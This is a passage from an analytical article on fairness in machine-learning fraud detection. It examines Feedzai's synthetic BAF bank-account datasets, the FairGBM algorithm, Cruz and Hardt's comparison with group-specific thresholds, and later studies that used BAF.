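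The remedies also differ by type of bias. In the experiments on private data, equalizing the groups' fraud rates in the training set, or hiding the group column from the model, was enough to balance error rates when prevalence was the only problem. When separability was the problem, equalizing fraud rates could not help because they were already equal, and hiding the group column widened the gap in false positive rates. Random forests were the fairest type of model under the other biases but the least fair under this one. A method tested on a single dataset could therefore look much better or worse than it is, which is the best argument for publishing a suite.

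The table gives approximate values. Where a variant changes over time, the first value applies to the six training months and the second to the two test months.

| Dataset | Younger / older share | Fraud rate, younger | Fraud rate, older | Added columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (private) | 80% / 20% | 1% | 2% | None |
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | None |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | None |
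| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | None |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud easier to detect among the younger group |
| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% | 1.7%, then 1.5% | None |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As in Variant III, then equally informative for both groups |

Jesus and colleagues also list a global fraud rate of 1.8%, which must be a slip. The group figures imply about 1.1%.

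In Variant IV, a model is trained on six months of data in which older applicants have nearly six times the fraud rate of younger ones, then tested on two months in which the rates are equal. A bank could face this problem if it collected its training data in a biased way. Variant V simulates fraudsters who adapt. For six months, the added columns make fraud among younger applicants easier to detect, and then they stop helping, as might happen if criminals had worked out which signals the bank was watching.

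All of these biases concern age. BAF also includes income and employment status, which a researcher could treat as protected attributes, but Li's list contains no column for race or gender. Results on BAF therefore can't show whether a method would protect women or ethnic minorities.

Jesus and colleagues put applicants over 50 in the older group and the rest in the younger one. They chose that age as a compromise between group size and the difference in fraud rates, and they encourage others to try different cut-offs. But in Li's list, the value 50 stands for everyone from 50 to 59. A researcher who applies "over 50" to the age column would therefore put all applicants in their fifties in the younger group, and the results would not be comparable with those of someone who starts the older group at 50.

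### The baseline experiment

To find out how hard the datasets are, Jesus and colleagues sampled 100 sets of LightGBM hyperparameters and trained a model with each set on every dataset. They trained on the first six months of data and tested on the last two. As in Feedzai's other work, they measured performance by recall at a 5% FPR and fairness by the FPR ratio. None of the models had a fairness constraint.

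On Base, the models with the highest recall had an FPR ratio of around 0.3. The group rates behind that ratio do not appear in the paper, but a rough calculation is possible. Let y be the false positive rate for younger applicants and o the rate for older ones. If younger people are 77% of honest applicants,

0.77y + 0.23o = 5% and y = 0.3o,

which gives y ≈ 3.3% and o ≈ 10.8%. In this illustration, the bank would refuse about one in 30 honest younger applicants and one in nine honest older ones. Older people would be less than a quarter of the honest applicants but half of those wrongly refused. The direction of the gap is not peculiar to this experiment. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, a later Feedzai dataset built on Base, also note that models trained on these data raise more false alerts for clients aged 50 and over.

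If precision and recall were equal across groups, the difference in fraud rates would produce a ratio of 0.5. The ratio in Base is 0.3, well below that, so the models must also separate honest applicants from fraudsters better in some groups than in others. A bank could not expect to close the gap just by balancing the fraud rates.

In Variant II, the older group has nearly five times the fraud rate of the younger group. By the same calculation, the ratio should fall to about 0.2, but the models were about as fair as on Base. Jesus and colleagues do not explain why. The ratio also does not show how high each group's FPR is. With groups of equal size, a ratio of 0.3 at a 5% overall FPR means an FPR of about 2.3% for younger applicants and 7.7% for older ones. An honest older applicant would therefore be less likely to be refused than on Base, even though the fairness scores are about the same.

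In Variant I, fraud rates are equal across groups, but the older group is only 10% of applicants. Many models were fairer on it than on Base, though fairness varied more from model to model. This fits the earlier finding about small groups. On Variant III, the added columns raised recall, and fairness stayed about the same as on Base.

Performance suffered most when bias changed over time. Recall was lower on Variant IV than on Variant II because what the models had learned about older applicants no longer held in the test months. Recall fell much more from Variant III to Variant V, with no gain in fairness. The five models with the highest recall on Base were not necessarily the best on the variants, and on Variants IV and V several others combined recall and fairness better. This is a problem for any bank that selects a model using past data, including one that uses Fairband.

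Some of that reshuffling may be due to chance. Jesus and colleagues set aside no validation data and picked the top five models by their recall on the test months, so part of those models' lead on Base was probably luck, and they would have slipped somewhat on any new dataset. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds. They also published only one sample of each variant, whereas Pombal, Cruz and colleagues generated ten datasets for each bias and found that fairness could change drastically from one to another. The unexpected result on Variant II could therefore be specific to that sample. The large fall in recall on Variant V is easier to trust, because the researchers removed a signal that the models had been trained to use.

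Jesus and colleagues suggest that users reserve some months for choosing hyperparameters and thresholds, or move the training window forward through time as a bank would. They deliberately left it to others to test fairness methods, such as FairGBM, on the suite.

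## How other researchers used and tested the two releases

André Cruz, FairGBM's first author, later compared it with group thresholds, a test the FairGBM paper had left out. By then he was at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, working with Moritz Hardt, who had helped introduce this kind of post-processing in 2016. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found that no method they tried, including FairGBM, did better than applying group thresholds to the most accurate model. The result favors Hardt's earlier work, but it is easier to believe because it also counts against Cruz's own algorithm.

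### Putting the methods on an equal footing

Many earlier papers had reported improvements on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt argue that two common mistakes distorted these comparisons.

One mistake is to compare methods that leave different amounts of slack, meaning the gap that remains between groups. Training methods such as FairGBM usually leave a small gap, whereas researchers typically use post-processing to remove the gap entirely. Closing the last few points lowers accuracy, so post-processing looks worse than it is. Cruz and Hardt wrote software that finds the best group thresholds for any chosen slack, so that they could compare every method at the same gap.

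The other mistake is comparing methods that use different base models. If FairGBM beats a logistic regression with group thresholds, the advantage may come from the boosted trees rather than the fairness constraint.

Unprocessing deals with this second problem. Post-processing picks a threshold for each group so as to minimize errors, subject to

|P(positive prediction | group a, outcome y) − P(positive prediction | group b, outcome y)| ≤ r

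for every pair of groups and both outcomes, where r is the slack. This criterion, equalized odds, combines predictive equality with equal opportunity. Unprocessing takes a model trained to be fair and solves the same problem with no limit on r. The scores stay the same, but the thresholds move to wherever accuracy is highest. The accuracy that results shows how good the underlying scores are. The numbers below are invented.

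| Model | Accuracy | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary training | 82.0% | 20 points |
| B, trained to be fair | 81.0% | 3 points |
| B after unprocessing | 81.6% | 18 points |
| A after post-processing to B's gap | 81.3% | 3 points |

A and B can't be ranked at first, because A is more accurate and B is fairer. Unprocessing B shows that A has better scores, 82.0% to 81.6%. With group thresholds, A is then more accurate than B at the same level of fairness.

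An ordinary model barely changes under unprocessing. Its scores are usually close to calibrated within each group, meaning that of the people who score 0.3, about 30% are positive cases whichever group they belong to. Cruz and Hardt prove that with perfectly calibrated scores the cheapest threshold is the same for every group:

t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

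If missing a fraudster cost a bank 19 times as much as refusing an honest applicant, the bank would minimize its losses by refusing anyone whose chance of fraud exceeded 1/20, or 5%, whatever their age. Any other threshold would cost it money. On the income task, after unprocessing, the fairness-trained models had similar accuracy and unfairness to the ordinary ones. This suggests that the two kinds of models had learned much the same things about people and differed mainly in their decision thresholds.

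### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt started with four ordinary types of model: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They added five fairness methods. Learned fair representations (LFR) and the correlation remover alter the data before training to weaken its links with group membership. Exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM act during training. Some pairings are impossible, which left 20 methods. They trained 50 versions of each with random hyperparameters, for a total of 1,000 models per dataset.

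The main tests used the five folktables tasks with four racial groups. Cruz and Hardt repeated them with only the two largest groups and added a test on a US survey of medical care, bringing the total to 11,000 models. In each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, chose the most accurate on validation data without regard to fairness, and post-processed that model to different levels of slack, in steps of one percentage point. They then compared all the models on separate test data.

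Among the pre- and in-processing methods, FairGBM and exponentiated gradient gave the best trade-offs, and neither was consistently ahead. FairGBM added little to the training time of ordinary boosting, while exponentiated gradient took at least ten times as long. These results support much of what the FairGBM paper reported about competing methods. But at every level of fairness in all 11 tests, the single post-processed model matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. Finding its thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were computed.

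Some of the ties are weak evidence. The medical survey covers only 49,075 people, and its confidence intervals are wide. The winning scores came from plain boosted trees on income and health insurance, but from a model trained with the correlation remover on commuting and employment, and from one trained with grid search on changes of address. The experiments show that the adjustment for fairness can wait until after training. They do not rule out that fairness-aware training sometimes produces slightly better scores, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation some of these methods use may be one reason.

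### Would the result hold for a bank?

None of these tests involved fraud. Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy instead of recall at a fixed false positive rate, and their tasks had a far higher share of positive cases than a bank sees. They also used only tabular data, though account-opening data is tabular too.

Theory gives good reason to expect a similar result. Suppose the bank must flag exactly 5% of honest applicants in each age group and wants to catch as much fraud as possible. It can then treat each group as a separate problem. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that the best rule ranks the group's applicants by their true probability of fraud and flags from the top. If a model's scores give that ranking, two thresholds, one for each group, are optimal, and no training method can beat them. FairGBM could beat LightGBM with group thresholds only by ranking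 applicants better within a group. Even then, the bank could apply group thresholds to FairGBM's scores.

The rarity of fraud is more of a problem for the ranking than for setting the thresholds. The model has few frauds to learn from, but the thresholds depend on the scores of honest applicants, who are plentiful. A month of the private bank data would contain roughly 12,000 honest older applicants, enough that chance alone would move a measured 5% false positive rate by about 0.2 points. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores may be further from optimal on small datasets and that researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing is not the best method.

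Thresholds that a bank sets in July might also be wrong by September if the data change. In the FairGBM paper, Cruz and colleagues objected that post-processing may not generalize to new data. In the later study, thresholds chosen on validation data did carry over to test data, but the census records all come from 2018, so the study didn't test changes from year to year. FairGBM has the same weakness because its constraints apply to the training months, and retraining a model takes longer than resetting two thresholds.

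FairGBM still has the practical advantage of not needing to know an applicant's group at decision time. That advantage mostly disappears for age if the model already takes age as an input.

The law may matter more than the availability of the data. With group thresholds, two applicants with identical scores can get different answers because one is older. This is explicit differential treatment, even when its purpose is to equalize error rates. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, cite US insurance rules, including initiatives in Colorado and New York, that prohibit "unfair discrimination". That phrase alone does not make clear whether a corrective threshold is discrimination or a remedy for it, and the rules concern insurers. A bank would have to establish what it may do in each country and for each attribute, and consider whether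 using age to train FairGBM raises the same objection.

*Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) presents Feedzai's open-source framework for fairness experiments, which can be used to compare FairGBM with post-processing methods on the BAF datasets. The framework offers 15 methods and 11 datasets through one interface, searches for hyperparameters, and plots each method's fairness and performance with confidence intervals. The developers wanted to fix gaps in Fairlearn and AIF360, two popular packages that leave users to set up data splits and hyperparameter searches themselves. The paper gives no results comparing FairGBM with group thresholds on BAF. For a bank choosing between the two, that comparison would be the most useful next experiment, with recall measured at a 5% false positive rate and the data split by month.

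### What researchers have done with BAF

Feedzai's own researchers have used BAF to study learning to defer, in which a model decides some cases and passes others to a human reviewer. Their FiFAR dataset extends Base for this purpose. A related tool, OpenL2D, simulates expert decisions on any tabular dataset, and Feedzai presents it as a way to study cooperation between people and AI on public data. This work bears on fairness because human review can reduce the harm of a false positive. If a person checks a flagged application before the bank refuses it, an honest applicant may suffer only a delay, provided the reviewer doesn't repeat the model's mistake.

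Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, used Base to study "doubly imbalanced" data, where both fraud and one of the groups are rare. Without rebalancing, logistic regression and random forests caught almost no fraud, and a support vector machine flagged nobody. LFR, one of the methods Cruz and Hardt tested, also flagged nobody. This is probably partly because few applicants score above a 50% cut-off when fraud is this rare.

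When the researchers trained LFR on data that were half fraud, it caught 53% of the fraudsters in the test set. But about 49 of every 50 people it flagged were honest, and its accuracy of 72% implies a false positive rate of around 28%, far above any limit a bank would accept. The ordinary classifiers appear to do much better in the same table, with a precision of around 77%. Given their recall and accuracy, that precision is impossible on a test set with 1% fraud, so the researchers must have tested them on balanced data.

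Yalcin and colleagues then searched for a better balance. They varied the share of older applicants in the training data, the share of fraud, and the difference in fraud rates between the age groups. To save time, they ran the search on 5,000 rows, with 1,000 in each test set. They measured fairness by the disparate impact (DI) ratio, the share of older applicants whom the model flags divided by the share of younger ones, and treated values from 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable. The table shows results for the models from the finer of two searches, first on the small test set and then on one of 100,000 rows.

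| Model | DI ratio, small test | DI ratio, large test | Recall, large test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.51 | 19% |
| Naive Bayes | 1.01 | 0.55 | 1% |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 | 22% |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.55 | 30% |
| LFR | 0.93 | 0.78 | 48% |

The near-perfect ratios did not hold on the larger set. A thousand rows contain only about 11 frauds and 43 applicants who count as older under the researchers' definition, so a search over many settings can easily find one that looks fair by luck. The researchers describe the results on the larger set as nearly consistent, but all five ratios fall outside their own acceptable range. The gap also reversed direction, with most of these models flagging older people only about half as often as younger ones, although the older group had the higher fraud rate.

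A DI ratio of 1 is a questionable target here because the ratio counts everyone the model flags, including fraudsters. In the researchers' training data, 3.5% of the older group's applications were fraudulent, compared with 1.0% of the younger group's. A perfect detector would therefore have a DI ratio of about 3.5 and fail their test without wrongly flagging anyone. The FPR ratio avoids this problem because it is calculated only from honest applicants.

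The ambiguity in BAF's age column also seems to have affected the study by Yalcin and colleagues. They define the older group as people aged 50 or over, but it makes up only 4.3% of their training data, compared with 23% in the published description of Base. Their code probably counted people in their fifties as young, so their results cannot be compared directly with Feedzai's.

Dong and Quan used BAF to study a different kind of fairness. They call a model counterfactually fair if changing only an applicant's age doesn't change its prediction. They built a simplified transformer, a type of neural network that learns how strongly each feature should influence the others. During training, they substituted each of the nine age bands in turn and penalized the network when the substitution changed its internal weights.

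On the test data, the penalty reduced the average effect of changing someone's age from 0.073 to zero. The area under the ROC curve, a general measure of how well a model ranks fraud above honest applications, fell only slightly, from 0.893 to 0.891. But the largest difference in true positive rates between age bands fell only from 86 to 71 percentage points. A large gap can remain because other features, such as how long someone has lived at an address, vary with age. A model trained without the age column would also score zero on the counterfactual measure. Dong and Quan offer some evidence that their method does more than remove the direct effect of age, since it also reduced the network's attention to several features associated with age.

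The 71-point gap should also be treated with caution. The test figures for all six models are multiples of one-seventh (4/7, 5/7 or 6/7), which suggests that they depend on an age band with only seven fraudulent applications. One additional detection could account for the whole improvement from 86 to 71 points. On the much larger training set, the gap fell from 60 to 23 points, which is better evidence that the penalty helped, but doesn't show that it would narrow the gap for new applicants. Dong and Quan do not report the gap in false positive rates separately, and their BAF comparison covers only neural networks, so it does not show how FairGBM would have performed.

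### The objection to synthetic data

All of these studies rely on BAF's synthetic data. In *Tabular Data Generation*, Zein and Urvoy (2022) trained strong classifiers such as XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, to tell synthetic tables from fresh real ones. On several datasets, the classifiers did so almost perfectly. The generators had the most trouble with numerical columns that have irregular distributions or mix continuous and discrete values. The study was not about BAF, but BAF has columns of this kind, including the hourly application rates that are sometimes negative.

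BAF can be a good benchmark even if its data is recognizably synthetic, but the method that performs best on it should also perform best on the real data. Outsiders can't check this because the bank's records are private. Feedzai could check it by running the same fairness methods on both datasets and publishing the two rankings, which would reveal nothing about individual applicants.

### Licensing and uptake

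Feedzai described FairGBM as an "open-source release for non-commercial uses", which contradicts the usual definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains that definition, requires a license to allow use for any purpose, including business. Researchers can inspect and run FairGBM's public code, but in the documentation Cruz and colleagues direct commercial users to a Feedzai email address. The same page carries a badge reading "OSI license", which could mislead a company into thinking it needs no permission. In an interview that Feedzai published, Pedro Saleiro, one of the algorithm's developers, invited universities and non-profits to try the code and asked anyone who wanted it in a product to get in touch.

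This is a barrier for a rival fraud-detection firm or a bank. Group thresholds need no special training software, and Cruz and Hardt have released their own code for setting them. FairGBM's developers also maintain it only for Linux, although they provide a workaround for other systems.

The academic reception has been good, but there is little public evidence of use outside Feedzai. The machine learning conference ICLR accepted Cruz and colleagues' FairGBM paper as a poster in 2023. The following year, it selected Cruz and Hardt's study, which found a simpler method at least as good, for an oral presentation. In March 2025, the FairGBM code repository had 103 stars, which are users' bookmarks, and five forks, which are copies made by others to work on. Its developers had last updated it in June 2024. These figures suggest modest interest, though they would not show whether a bank used FairGBM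 privately or through Feedzai's own products.
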